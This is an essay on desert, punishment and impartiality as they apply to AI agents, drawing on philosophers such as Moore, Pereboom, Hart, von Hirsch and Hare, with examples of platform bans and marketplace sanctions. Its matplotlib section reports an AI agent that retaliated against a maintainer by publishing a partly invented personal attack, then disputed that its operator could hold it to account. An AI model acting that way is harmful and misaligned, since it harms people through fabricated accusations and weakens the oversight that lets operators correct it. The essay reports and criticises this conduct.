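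Meta said in March that it would rely more on AI both to detect violations and to handle appeals. Its spokesman told the *Times* that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had made the five bans the newspaper asked about. But AI could wrongly ban fewer people and still leave more wrongful bans in place after appeals. Suppose human staff wrongly ban 100 people and human reviewers reverse half of those bans on appeal, which leaves 50. If AI wrongly bans 87 and an automated appeal reverses a quarter, about 65 remain. An appeal is most useful when it isn't prone to the same mistakes as the original decision. The Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to make those decisions by automation alone.

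Users of AI services have made similar complaints. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号*, published by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 on November 8, 2026, collected social media reports of a wave of ChatGPT bans, some without an email to the user. Many of the users had apparently resold access or shared accounts, but others said they had done neither. The reports also mentioned student accounts and accounts from countries with lower prices, such as Turkey and Egypt. If OpenAI treated a user's country as grounds for suspicion, it was judging those users partly by their group. OpenAI had made no public statement about the bans, so their scale and cause are uncertain.

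The same article describes an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" because of reverse engineering, which means taking software apart to see how it works. Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account, apologised and told the researcher that it had never prohibited reverse engineering. Eleven days is a long time for someone whose work depends on the service, and a banned user can also lose saved prompts, half-finished projects and material for clients. A service that suspects an account could first block only the risky requests and let the owner download their work. This would protect the public nearly as well and do much less harm if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

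## Whether wrongdoers deserve worse treatment, and from whom

The security researcher whom OpenAI banned by mistake could fairly complain that the ban was undeserved, but someone who really had used ChatGPT to break into computers could not. Many people would go further and say that such a user deserves a ban even if it deters and protects nobody. If they are right, an AI agent has a reason to treat wrongdoers worse that doesn't depend on incentives or prediction.

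### The parts of a desert claim

Joel Feinberg, in *Doing and Deserving* (1970), analysed desert as a relation between a person, what the person deserves, and the basis for deserving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* adds that many claims also involve a distributor, the party who should give the person what they deserve. For example, someone might claim that the seller of the leaking seals deserves to have the pump-repair firm withhold its next order, because the seller sold untested seals as tested.

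Desert differs from entitlement, which comes from the rules of an existing institution. If the seals came with a guarantee, the firm is entitled to a refund whether or not the seller was at fault. The two can also conflict. If a grandfather leaves his fortune to a rich, vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor, kind one, the vicious grandchild is entitled to the money but doesn't deserve it.

Only some facts about a person can make them deserve something. Punishing an innocent person might deter others, but the person doesn't deserve punishment for that reason. Many philosophers also hold that people can't deserve something because of what they will do later. A forecast that a seller will cheat next month may justify asking for a deposit now, but the seller doesn't yet deserve to lose anything.

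To get from desert to worse treatment by an AI agent, we need four premises:

1. The other party culpably did wrong.
2. Culpable wrongdoers deserve to fare worse, in proportion to the wrong.
3. If someone deserves to fare worse, somebody has a reason to make them fare worse.
4. This AI agent is a proper party to do it.

### Whether an AI counterpart can be culpable

Someone can do wrong without being culpable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) gives the example of a person who takes someone else's computer, either because he reasonably believes it is his own or because a villain has threatened to break his child's legs. A seller whose supplier lied about the tests is like the person who takes the computer by mistake. The purchasing agent can see that forty seals leaked but usually can't see what the seller knew, so it has much better evidence of harm than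 of culpability.

If the counterpart is an AI agent, we also need to ask whether it can be responsible for a wrong and whether it can understand a punishment as condemnation rather than just hardship. Philosophers already ask both questions about young children, and they disagree about whether states and corporations can deserve punishment.

On one influential view, associated with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for what they do if they can recognise reasons and act on them. AI agents can do something like this. A seller's agent may well be able to explain why it is dishonest to describe untested seals as tested, and correct the description when a buyer objects. Someone who thinks culpability also requires ill will or consciousness will be much more doubtful that the agent is culpable.

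Even a culpable AI agent can't deserve to fare worse if nothing can be bad for it, and it is uncertain whether anything can be. When the pump-repair firm cancels an order, the seller's owner loses money, but the agent may be no worse off.

If only the operator can be culpable, then what the operator deserves depends on the operator's own fault, which may differ greatly from what the agent did. An operator who knew that the agent was inventing test results is responsible for fraud. One who carelessly told it to "close every sale" may only have been negligent, and philosophers disagree about whether negligence is enough to deserve punishment. What the operator deserves also doesn't change if the developer retrains the model or the operator starts a new copy.

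If a careful operator's agent goes wrong in a way nobody could have foreseen, perhaps no one is to blame. The buyer can still claim a refund and ask for a deposit next time, but cannot justify a penalty on the grounds that someone deserves it.

### Whether the culpable deserve to fare worse

The best-known modern defence of retributivism, by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, relies on cases like this one. A judge must sentence a man convicted of rape, whom illness has since left unable to hurt anyone. The judge could secretly send him to a pleasant island and release staged film of him in prison clothes, so that the public would believe he was suffering and the deterrent effect would be the same. Most people think this would be unjust. Moore sees no reason to distrust that intuition, and concludes that wrongdoers deserve punishment even when it does no other good.

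He also hopes that if he had committed a terrible crime, he would "feel guilty unto death" and welcome punishment, and he thinks it condescending to expect less of others. Critics reply that a person's guilt doesn't entitle others to add to their suffering, and that the guilt may be enough. The intuition could also come from a desire for revenge. Someone who shares it about the rapist may not share it about a seller who lied about forty seals.

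Shelly Kagan's *The Geometry of Desert* (2012) gives a more exact account. Each person deserves a certain level of well-being, and an outcome is better, as far as desert goes, the closer the person is to that level. Suppose a dishonest seller deserves a level of 2, while an honest one deserves 10. If the dishonest seller is at 6, a loss that brings him down to 2 is an improvement. If he is at −3, a further loss makes things worse. Since 2 is positive, someone could accept this example without believing that anyone deserves to suffer. *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014), which broadly follows Feinberg and Kagan, does hold that vicious people deserve to suffer, and that the value lies in the combination of vice and suffering.

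Kagan's account is hard for a purchasing agent to apply because the agent knows about the seals but almost nothing about the rest of the owner's life. If the owner is seriously ill or nearly bankrupt, he may already be worse off than he deserves.

John Rawls doubted that people deserve particular shares of income independently of institutions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that nobody deserves their natural talents, or the upbringing that helps them make an effort. People who follow the rules of just institutions can legitimately expect the benefits those rules assign, and are entitled to them. On this view, a seller's character does not merit any particular number of orders apart from the market's rules. A market may still penalise dishonest sellers, but only under rules that are fair to everyone.

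The rules have to be just. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a slave society's rules may require strong people to work without pay, but nobody deserves that treatment because of their strength. Rawls also didn't extend his argument straightforwardly to crime. He thought it misleading to treat punishment as the reverse of distributing income, because the criminal law upholds duties that people have even without the law, such as not injuring others. His view therefore doesn't directly contradict Moore's about violent crime. It matters more for platforms and markets, where many offences break rules that could easily have been different.

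Derk Pereboom rejects the premise altogether. He argues in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) that people lack the kind of control over their actions that they would need to deserve blame or punishment. His argument uses four versions of a story in which a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons:

- Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's reasoning from moment to moment.
- They programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, though not always.
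- His family and community trained him to reason that way.
- He is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom thinks that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first version, and that no difference between one version and the next is large enough to change this. Defenders of responsibility either find such a difference or accept that even the programmed Plum deserves blame, since he still weighs reasons and chooses.

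An AI agent resembles the programmed Plum more closely than any human does, because a developer trained it and an operator wrote its instructions. Someone could reject Pereboom's conclusion for ordinary people but accept it for AI agents. They would then have to ask whether the developer or the operator was culpable.

Pereboom thinks society may still detain dangerous people, and he compares this to quarantine, which also confines people who don't deserve it. By the same reasoning, society may not restrict offenders more than the danger requires, must treat them decently and try to rehabilitate them, and must release them once they are no longer dangerous. Gregg Caruso has developed this into a public-health model that gives more attention to the social causes of crime.

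The quarantine model supports caution toward wrongdoers without assuming they deserve worse treatment. An AI service that followed it could review a user's risky requests, or block those requests until the user proved who they were. YouTube's one-year wait for banned creators would be hard to justify under this model when the creators are clearly harmless.

One objection is that the model would also permit detaining dangerous people who have done nothing wrong. This is less worrying for an AI service, because proving one's identity is far less burdensome than detention. Saul Smilansky objects that if offenders deserve no hardship, society owes them very comfortable confinement, which would be expensive and deter few people. A service can meet this objection at less expense than a prison can, by blocking only the risky requests.

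### A reason to punish or a limit on punishment

Suppose the dishonest seller deserves to be shut out of a marketplace for three months. According to Moore, this is reason enough to shut it out, even if nobody else learns of the penalty. *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* quotes his claim that punishing the guilty achieves a good, "namely justice", without reference to other consequences. The paper adds that if we define justice in retributive terms, we should admit that a just punishment can still be morally wrong.

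Moore himself accepts that other goods can outweigh the small good of punishing a minor wrong. If a purchasing agent investigated who lied about each faulty part just to give every liar what they deserve, it would probably waste more of its employer's money than the justice was worth.

H. L. A. Hart, by contrast, used desert only as a ceiling on penalties whose purpose is to prevent crime. Suppose a cheat deserves at most a three-month exclusion from a marketplace, but a two-year exclusion would deter other cheats. A marketplace that cared only about deterrence would impose two years, while one that followed Hart would stop at three months. If no exclusion would deter anyone, the marketplace that followed Hart would impose none.

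The ceiling rules out some of the worst punishments that deterrence alone could justify. In a case from the philosopher E. F. Carritt, officials can't catch the people behind a wave of cruel crimes, so they hang an innocent man whom everyone believes to be guilty. Hanging him might save lives by deterring further crimes, but he deserves no punishment.

Using desert only as a ceiling raises a logical difficulty. If the seller deserves three months, that seems to be a reason to impose three months, but Hart's view denies this. A defender can say instead that wrongdoers forfeit some of their protection against being used to deter others, but it isn't clear that what they forfeit will be in proportion to the wrong.

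An agent can respect a ceiling on sanctions while unsure whether anyone deserves to fare worse, because it only has to avoid penalties that would be excessive even if wrongdoers did deserve to fare worse. If Pereboom is right, that ceiling is zero. Desert doesn't limit precautions in the same way, since quarantine can be justified even though the patient deserves no hardship. Precautions need other limits, such as using the mildest measure that works.

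It also matters whether the treatment takes away something the person had a claim to. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes punishment as a hardship, or at least the loss of a benefit the person would otherwise be entitled to. The seller was never entitled to the firm's next order, so a single refusal is barely a punishment in this sense. A marketplace that excludes the seller from all its buyers comes much closer to punishing the seller.

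### Who may punish

David Dolinko (1991) argued that someone can deserve something without anyone having a right to give it to them. He imagined a father who leaves nearly everything to his worthless son and very little to his loving one. The loving son deserves at least half, but nobody may take the money from his brother and give it to him.

Critics similarly need standing, meaning the right to criticise. In *Desert and Previous Convictions in Sentencing*, von Hirsch (1981) follows the philosopher John Kleinig in separating the grounds for condemning someone from who is entitled to do it. A stranger who criticises my private conduct is intruding, even if a friend may make the same criticism. People can also lose standing. If the pump-repair firm had hinted that it would accept untested seals at a lower price, it would have little standing to complain about the seller's honesty.

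Punishing someone usually requires authority as well as standing. A customer may tell a waiter he was rude, but only the restaurant may dock his pay. Leora Dahan Katz holds that the duty to respond to a wrong falls on people in the right relationship to the wrongdoer, which explains why a passer-by may not respond in their place.

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* that where there is no government, everyone may punish those who break the law of nature, because otherwise nobody would enforce it. Only the victim may also claim compensation. Locke admitted that people are biased in their own favour and that anger leads them to punish too harshly, and he saw government as the remedy. Modern philosophers disagree about how much of this right people keep once there is a state. Some think that anyone may in principle punish a wrongdoer and that only political considerations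 restrict this, while Antony Duff denies that private people keep any right to punish crimes.

Locke's view has some appeal in a global market of AI agents, since few courts will hear a dispute over forty seals. But an agent that works for the buyer is likely to share the buyer's bias. Separate penalties can also add up to more than the seller deserves. If the seller deserves to lose $1,000, and fifty agents each learn of the fraud and impose that loss, the seller loses $50,000, even though each penalty would be proportionate on its own. If anyone may punish, each agent has to find out what penalties the others have already imposed.

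Agents can avoid much of this problem by doing only what their principals may do. A firm may stop buying from a seller, ask for a refund and leave an honest rating, and can have its agent do these things. It can't authorise the agent to fine the seller, because the firm has no right to do that itself.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun tried to punish someone. It had proposed a change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain matplotlib, and people download it about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he closed the request because the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code.

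The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and personal information and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It accused him of prejudice and of rejecting the code because he felt threatened and wanted to protect his "little fiefdom". It invented some of the details. In a second post, it listed the lessons it had learned, including that blog posts "create permanent documentation of bad behavior" and that one should fight back.

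The agent's case fails at the first premise, because Shambaugh had done nothing wrong. He had applied a published policy, and the maintainers had reserved that task for new programmers to learn on. The agent could have found this out by reading the discussion.

Even if Shambaugh had rejected good code out of spite, the agent would have had standing to complain, like anyone whose work is unfairly rejected, but no authority to punish him. It could have asked for an explanation or gone to the other maintainers. Instead it judged its own case, as Locke feared people would, and nobody had checked its evidence. The penalty also had no limit, and Shambaugh worried that an employer's AI might find the post years later and report that he was a bigot.

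It is harder to say what the agent deserved. Shambaugh publicly told the agent that its post was wholly inappropriate and would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off because the situation was so new. He was the victim, but as a maintainer he also had authority over who could contribute. He added that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct.

The agent apologised, but it later disputed that last point. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, it argued that a boss can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, whereas an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. It also pointed out that its operator did not tell it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the attack. The comment is muddled in places, and the argument is weak because an operator can switch an agent off. But it is at least an argument about reasons, which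 is some evidence for the capacity that Fischer and Ravizza think matters, though not evidence about whether anything could be bad for the agent.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. In messages that Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, but also not to be "an asshole". After the backlash, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack.

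Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent acted on its own, 20% likely that the operator directed it and 5% likely that a human was pretending to be an AI. The operator is guilty of a deliberate smear if they directed the attack, but was at most careless beforehand if the agent acted alone. The operator's conduct during the six days is easier to judge, because by then the operator knew what the agent had done and neither stopped it nor took the post down.

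Shambaugh didn't know the operator's name, so nobody could impose whatever penalty the operator deserved. He said he didn't want a witch hunt, and he withheld some clues to the operator's identity. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, which would protect other maintainers no matter who was to blame. He also asked GitHub, the site that hosts the code, to keep the account as a public record.

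### Blame without punishment

Some philosophers think that wrongdoing can call for a response even if nobody has a reason to make the wrongdoer suffer. P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) drew attention to reactions such as resentment, gratitude and hurt feelings. People have these reactions because they expect a certain regard from one another. They may take an "objective" attitude towards someone who is incapable of ordinary relationships, and ask only how to manage or treat the person. Strawson thought that the practice of holding people responsible doesn't need a proof of free will to justify it.

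T. M. Scanlon developed a related view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Suppose you learn that your friend Joe joined in cruel jokes about you at a party and repeated things you had told him in confidence. On Scanlon's account, you blame Joe when you judge that his attitude has damaged the friendship and change your own attitude accordingly. You might stop confiding in him or stop looking forward to his company. You needn't want him to suffer, and Scanlon finds it morally repugnant to think that anyone's suffering could be good in itself.

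The purchasing agent could respond to a dishonest seller in this way, by no longer accepting the seller's word about tests, giving it early notice of large orders, or doing it small favours. By the test used earlier, this is a sanction if the agent would continue it after the seller had become harmless. But it is a very mild one, because the agent withdraws goodwill that the seller had no right to demand and doesn't aim to make the seller worse off.

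Strawson saw punishment as continuous with blame, and the two can be hard to distinguish in practice. Losing a friend's trust hurts, and a small seller may suffer more from losing a loyal customer than from a fine. Dahan Katz argues that carrying on as before can amount to acquiescing in a wrong, so some change in the relationship may be required. That seems right when the wrongdoer and the victim already have a relationship, but it gives little support to an agent joining a boycott of a seller it has never dealt with.

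### Whether a third offence deserves more than a first

A record may also affect what a wrongdoer deserves by making a new offence worse. Suppose a marketplace suspends sellers for knowingly describing untested goods as tested, and the penalty would be 12 weeks if only the current offence counted. The penalty for knowingly selling dangerous goods, a more serious offence, is 20 weeks. This table uses illustrative numbers to show how different views would treat a seller who keeps lying about tests.

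| View | First offence | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 12 weeks | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Lost mitigation | 6 weeks | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Added culpability | 12 weeks | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Doubling ladder | 12 weeks | 24 | 48 | 96 |

Defenders of the flat view say the third lie does no more harm than the first, and the seller has already served the penalties for the earlier ones. George Fletcher suspected that people who want heavier penalties for repeat offenders really want to punish defiance. A parent may treat a child's second disobedience as a challenge to authority, but Fletcher thought officials in a liberal society shouldn't take crime personally.

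Von Hirsch defends a discount for first offenders, which they gradually lose as they reoffend. A first offender can plead that the act was out of character. The plea affects how far we should condemn the person, not how wrong the act was, and it deserves some weight because even people with good self-control can fail in a moment of weakness. First offenders should also have a chance to take the criticism seriously and change. After a few repetitions the plea carries no weight, and the penalty stays at the full 12 weeks however many offences follow.

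He denies that this punishes anyone twice for an old offence, since repeat offenders only stop getting the discount. He also denies that it punishes disobedience. If a friend reproaches me more sharply for a second selfish act, she is complaining that I was selfish again, not that I disobeyed her, since she never had authority over me.

Richard Singer objected that giving first offenders less is the same as giving repeat offenders more. Von Hirsch answers that we can tell a discount from a surcharge by comparing the penalties with what the offence would get if nobody looked at the record. If that is 12 weeks, penalties of 6, 9 and 12 weeks for successive offences involve only a discount, while penalties of 12, 18 and 24 weeks add a surcharge, even though the ratios are the same.

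The difference is large because most offenders may be new. Suppose 100 sellers are caught, 70 for a first offence, 20 for a second and 10 for a third. The average suspension is 12 weeks under the flat view, 7.2 under lost mitigation, 12.8 under added culpability and 18 under the doubling ladder.

Julian Roberts thinks previous convictions can make an offender more culpable. In *Punishing Persistence* (2008), he argues that the public would find it neither rational nor just to give the same sentence to a first offender and to someone with six convictions. But if courts could add as much as they liked, they would be punishing the whole record instead of the current offence. He therefore makes the record a secondary factor, with less weight than facts about the crime itself, such as premeditation or a vulnerable victim. The table caps the added penalty at 16 weeks, so that a persistent liar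 never gets more than a first-time seller of dangerous goods. Under the doubling ladder, the liar would get more than that seller at the second offence.

Roberts' appeal to public opinion shows that ignoring criminal records could make people trust the courts less, but people could be mistaken about what offenders deserve. A better argument for his view is that someone who has already been punished has had a particular reason to think about their conduct and arrange their life to avoid repeating it. Another possible argument is that repeated offences reveal a worse character. *Character and Repeat-Offender Sentencing* concludes that this argument is logically valid but depends on claims about character supported by doubtful evidence.

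English law is closer to Roberts' view than to von Hirsch's. Under the rule quoted in the Sentencing Council's *SA1 Previous convictions* (2019), courts must treat a relevant previous conviction as making the current offence more serious when they can reasonably do so. In the United States, a criminal record often adds much more to a sentence. Mitchell, Frase and colleagues (2018), in *Prior Record Enhancements at Sentencing*, call increases for past convictions universal but hard to justify. The Sentencing Project, which campaigns for shorter sentences, reports in *Re-Punished for the Past* (2026) that there is little evidence these increases make the public safer, and that they lengthen African Americans' sentences more than those of others. If it is right about safety, steep increases would have to be justified as deserved, and neither von Hirsch nor Roberts justifies them that way.

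Von Hirsch also limits which past acts count. A first serious offence still deserves a lighter sentence if the earlier ones were petty, and earlier offences of a different kind may matter less. He thinks courts should consider only proven crimes. He imagines an engineer convicted of fraud for the first time, after several employers have dismissed him for lying about his qualifications. His friends needn't believe that the fraud was out of character, but a court should still treat him as a first offender, because his other lies are none of the state's business. By the same reasoning, a marketplace that bases its penalties on what wrongdoers deserve shouldn't count an unproven complaint or an unreviewed automated flag as a previous offence.

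It is unclear whether an AI agent should get the discount. Von Hirsch says that a race of angels might not make allowances for a first wrong, because moments of weakness wouldn't be normal for them. An AI agent's first lie is also less likely to be a passing lapse than a sign of how it will act whenever the same situation comes up. The argument about a second chance fits better, provided that criticism can change the agent's later conduct. MJ Rathbun started each session afresh and relied on files for its memory, so a rebuke could have made a difference only by reaching those files or the operator. If the operator is the one who deserves the penalty, the operator can plead human weakness the first time an agent goes wrong. That plea is much less convincing if the operator learns of the fault and starts a thousand more copies with the same instructions.

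## The impartialist objections

Impartialists, who count everyone's interests equally, want any defence of conditioning treatment on past conduct to count in full the harm to those penalised. An operator whose agents keep lying may deserve a heavier penalty each time, but losing $1,000 still hurts that operator as much as it would hurt an honest one. Some impartialists also object that reciprocity leaves out those who have nothing to offer, that people don't have equal chances of a clean record, and that an agent owes everyone some decent treatment whatever they have done.

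### A wrongdoer's welfare counts as much as anyone's

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) held in *The Methods of Ethics* that one individual's good matters no more than another's, unless there is reason to expect more good from helping one of them. Peter Singer similarly asks for equal consideration of everyone's interests. On this view, if a seller supplied leaking seals last month, that can matter only for what it means for future outcomes. The seller may supply more leaking seals, and penalizing it may deter other sellers from doing the same, but its past conduct doesn't make its losses count for less.

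The objection applies to rewards too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) recounts William Godwin's example of a fire in which a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon, whose writing would benefit thousands, even if the chambermaid had been his own benefactor. An agent that followed Godwin would return a favour only if doing so did some further good.

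Counting people equally doesn't require treating them identically. In the encyclopedia's example, a court that jailed every accused person for a year would treat the guilty and the innocent alike, but not as equals.

To see what equal weight implies for a known cheat, suppose a charity's AI agent can give a $1,000 grant to one of two struggling sellers, and the money would do each the same amount of good. One seller is honest, while the other ships untested seals and will close without the grant. If the dishonest seller stays open another month, it will save $800 by skipping tests, and its buyers will lose $2,400 to leaks.

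| | Grant to the honest seller | Grant to the dishonest seller |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the grant to the seller | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Seller's savings from skipping tests | 0 | $800 |
| Buyers' losses | 0 | −$2,400 |
| Total | $1,000 | −$600 |

The grant does more harm than good even when the dishonest seller's gains count in full, including the money it saves by cheating. An agent that gave to every applicant regardless of past conduct would be generous at the buyers' expense, like the second-order free riders who help everyone and leave others to deal with the cheats. Singer makes a similar point in *How Are We to Live?* (1993), where he recommends tit-for-tat. He argues that turning the other cheek teaches cheats that they gain by cheating, and that other people then suffer.

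Singer's kind of conditioning is milder than a retributivist's, though. If the dishonest seller needed the grant so badly that it was worth $3,000 to them, the total would be $1,400 and the agent should choose them. And if that seller would stay open and keep cheating with or without the grant, the cheating would be no reason to prefer the other applicant, except for the example the grant might set.

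### Rules that an impartial person could choose

An agent that made these calculations for every applicant would often get them wrong, and applicants would soon learn what to tell it to get a grant. R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) offers a solution. Hare thought people should follow fairly simple principles in everyday life, and use full impartial reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. Only an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge could do without the simple principles. Even a fast AI agent lacks such knowledge, since it can't foresee what a seller will do next month. It also needs a rule that sellers can predict. Equal concern for everyone could therefore lead the charity to refuse grants to sellers who knowingly ship untested goods, until they start testing.

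Critics of rule-based theories ask what the agent should do when it knows that following the rule will do harm. Suppose a dishonest seller is closing for good tomorrow and needs a charity's grant to pay for heating. Refusing the grant protects no buyers, but an agent that makes an exception whenever its calculations favour one doesn't really have a rule. If the agent runs as thousands of copies, every copy will make the same exception, so the exception is effectively another rule. The charity can then ask whether sellers would exploit a known exception for businesses that are closing. Probably few would if they had to prove that they had closed.

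Hare's view covers how to act day to day and how to choose rules. Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, adds a third question, whether people apply the rules impartially. In his example, a company rewards its workers for productivity. A manager who gives more to those who produced more applies the rule impartially, as long as the manager bases the decision on past output and not on personal liking. An agent can apply a rule about past cheating in the same way.

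However, someone can apply a rule impartially after choosing it for selfish reasons. Hooker imagines hardworking people who campaign for rules that favour the hardworking, partly because they will benefit. Similarly, if established sellers persuaded a marketplace to bar anyone with fewer than fifty good ratings, the marketplace might apply the rule impartially even though the sellers wanted it to keep out competitors.

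Hooker also denies that equal concern for everyone should directly guide most decisions. Someone who followed it without limits would divert an employer's money to Oxfam whenever they could get away with it, which he calls absurd. The pump-repair firm's purchasing agent is spending the firm's money, so it shouldn't overpay a seller just because the seller is poor. The charity's agent is more like Hooker's head of a UN food programme, whose job is to consider everyone's welfare equally but who may not use fraud or robbery to promote it.

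Brian Barry reached a similar position in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) without adding up benefits. He thought people may favour their friends and projects in daily life, as long as nobody could reasonably reject the rules they live under. He called this second-order impartiality. It protects individuals more than Hare's approach does. If banning one petty cheat for life saved each of a million buyers a dollar, the total savings might justify the ban on Hare's approach, but the cheat could reasonably reject a rule that took away a livelihood to save each buyer a dollar.

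These replies answer most of the first objection. An impartialist can support deposits, refusals and even penalties that outlast the danger, if deterrence depends on people expecting them. But an impartialist can't support making a wrongdoer worse off when this helps no one.

### Those who can't return a favour

David Hume, in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would place no restraint on us. Justice as mutual advantage, the theory that justice consists of terms self-interested people accept because each of them gains, has the same result. David Gauthier, who defended a version of it in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities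 from birth fall outside such a morality. Future people also fall outside it, since someone born in 2200 cannot help or harm us.

Barry objected that such a theory gives no protection to those who most need it. He also thought that its terms depend on bargaining power, so a party that becomes stronger has a reason to abandon the agreement. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that social contract theories confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. Perhaps only traders can negotiate the rules of a pesticide market, but those rules also affect children and animals living near the fields. Sidgwick thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" for utilitarians to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being.

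A defender of mutual advantage can answer that the theory at least gives selfish people a reason to be just. Barry thought it absurd to demand this of a theory. *A Theory of Impartial Justice* (Cross, 2001) opens with a passage in which he mocks the idea that a theory must "pick people up by the scruff of the neck" and force them to behave. Giving the selfish a reason to be just matters even less for AI agents, because developers have some influence over what an agent cares about and needn't appeal only to its self-interest.

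This is a powerful objection to mutual advantage as a complete theory of justice, but a much weaker one to conditioning on past conduct, because an infant has no bad record. If designers make an agent help anyone without a record by default, it can refuse a seller who cheated and still help people who will never be able to repay it. The objection does apply to the Bayesian Reciprocator described earlier, because it gives no weight to anyone outside its own type, however kind they have been.

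Lawrence Becker's *Reciprocity* (1986) defends a position of this sort. Becker treats reciprocity as one virtue among others, so it needn't account for everything we owe. He thinks we should return good for good in proportion, make up for harm we do, and resist evil without doing evil in return. Under the last principle, the purchasing agent could ask for a deposit or take its business elsewhere, but not spread false stories about the seller.

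Indirect reciprocity could give the helpless some protection, if observers gave a bad reputation to anyone who mistreated an animal or a child. But this would work only if the observers already cared about animals and children. The standard models don't show whether observers would care, because in those models every recipient is also a potential donor.

### Unequal chances of a clean record

Two sellers' records can differ by more than their conduct did. Both might skip the same test, but by luck only one ships seals that leak. Or both might ship leaking seals, but only one has enough savings to refund the buyer before a complaint reaches the marketplace.

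Uneven detection can distort the records of whole groups. Suppose one in ten sellers in each of two towns ships bad goods. Inspectors catch 20% of the bad sellers in the first town and 60% in the second, and never accuse a good one.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers who ship bad goods | 10% | 10% |
| Sellers with a bad record | 2% | 6% |
| Share of sellers with clean records who ship bad goods | 8.2% | 4.3% |

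The two towns are equally honest, though a buyer who looked only at the records would think the second three times as dishonest as the first. A clean record from the second town is better evidence of good conduct, because inspectors there have already caught most of the cheats. An agent that became wary of everyone from the second town would wrongly distrust people with clean records, who are more likely to be honest than people with clean records from the first.

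Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, cite estimates that 25% of the black population in the United States has a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. We can't tell from those figures alone how much of the gap comes from differences in conduct, poverty, policing or the courts.

The usual reply is that a rule that everyone knows and can follow treats like cases alike. If everyone knows that selling untested seals leads to a suspension, any seller can avoid suspension by testing them. A seller who could easily have tested has a weak complaint, even if a rival also sold untested seals and wasn't suspended. Similarly, drivers can't escape a speeding fine by pointing to other speeders the police didn't catch.

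That reply fails if the police stop only drivers from one neighbourhood. Even if the rule is the same for everyone, those who run the system know they enforce it unequally. Inspecting sellers at random would help, as would comparing the number of violations with the number of inspections. The reply also fails if those who judge conduct are biased, like the language models whose verdicts changed with people's names.

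The argument that a rule is impartial because it applies to everyone is weakest when obeying the rule is much harder for some people than for others. In an 1894 novel, Anatole France mocked the "majestic equality" of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. A marketplace that suspends any seller who can't pay for an expensive laboratory test within a day is open to the same criticism. It could accept a cheaper test or allow more time.

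A seller too poor to test its seals is still more likely to ship bad ones, so a buyer may have reason to be cautious even when a penalty would be unfair. But requiring a large deposit would burden that seller far more than a rich one. The buyer could get much the same protection by starting with a small order or testing a sample itself, without excluding the seller for being poor.

### What an agent owes everyone

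Immanuel Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that we can't deny all respect even to a vicious person, and he rejected punishments such as having someone torn apart by dogs. If he was right, an agent owes everyone a minimum level of treatment, whatever they have done.

One of the two main replies is that wrongdoers forfeit their claims on others. Locke even said that people may destroy a murderer as they would a lion or a tiger. But forfeiting some protections doesn't mean forfeiting all of them. Someone who cheats a buyer over forty seals may lose any claim to the buyer's trust without becoming a fair target for threats.

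The other reply is that guaranteed good treatment weakens the incentive to behave. How much it does so depends on how generous the minimum is. In the earlier donation game, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, helping paid better than never helping only if donors knew more than 20% of reputations. If agents that never help now receive a minimum worth m even from donors who know their reputation, that share rises to 1/(5 − m), which is 25% with a minimum worth 1 and 40% with one worth 2.5. At 4 or above, helping never pays better. (This assumes that the minimum takes almost nothing from those who provide it.)

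The minimum should therefore consist mostly of things that are easy to give and that people don't cheat to obtain. For an AI agent, honesty is a good candidate. The purchasing agent may refuse to deal with the seller and keep its methods of checking seals private, but it shouldn't promise an order it doesn't intend to place. It should also say clearly that it is refusing, so the seller can look for other buyers.

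A second candidate is basic information in an emergency. If a user with a long record of fraud writes that a friend is bleeding heavily, the agent should explain how to press on the wound and tell the user to call an ambulance. *Claude's Constitution* requires something like this regardless of an operator's instructions. The information may be worth far more than 4 to the person who needs it, but hardly anyone would give up fraud for fear of losing it.

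The agent should also not be cruel to a cheat. Refusing the order already protects the buyer, and taunting or humiliating the cheat would add suffering without adding much deterrence. If the cheat is an AI agent, it is uncertain whether cruelty could harm it, but lying to it can still harm the people it works for.

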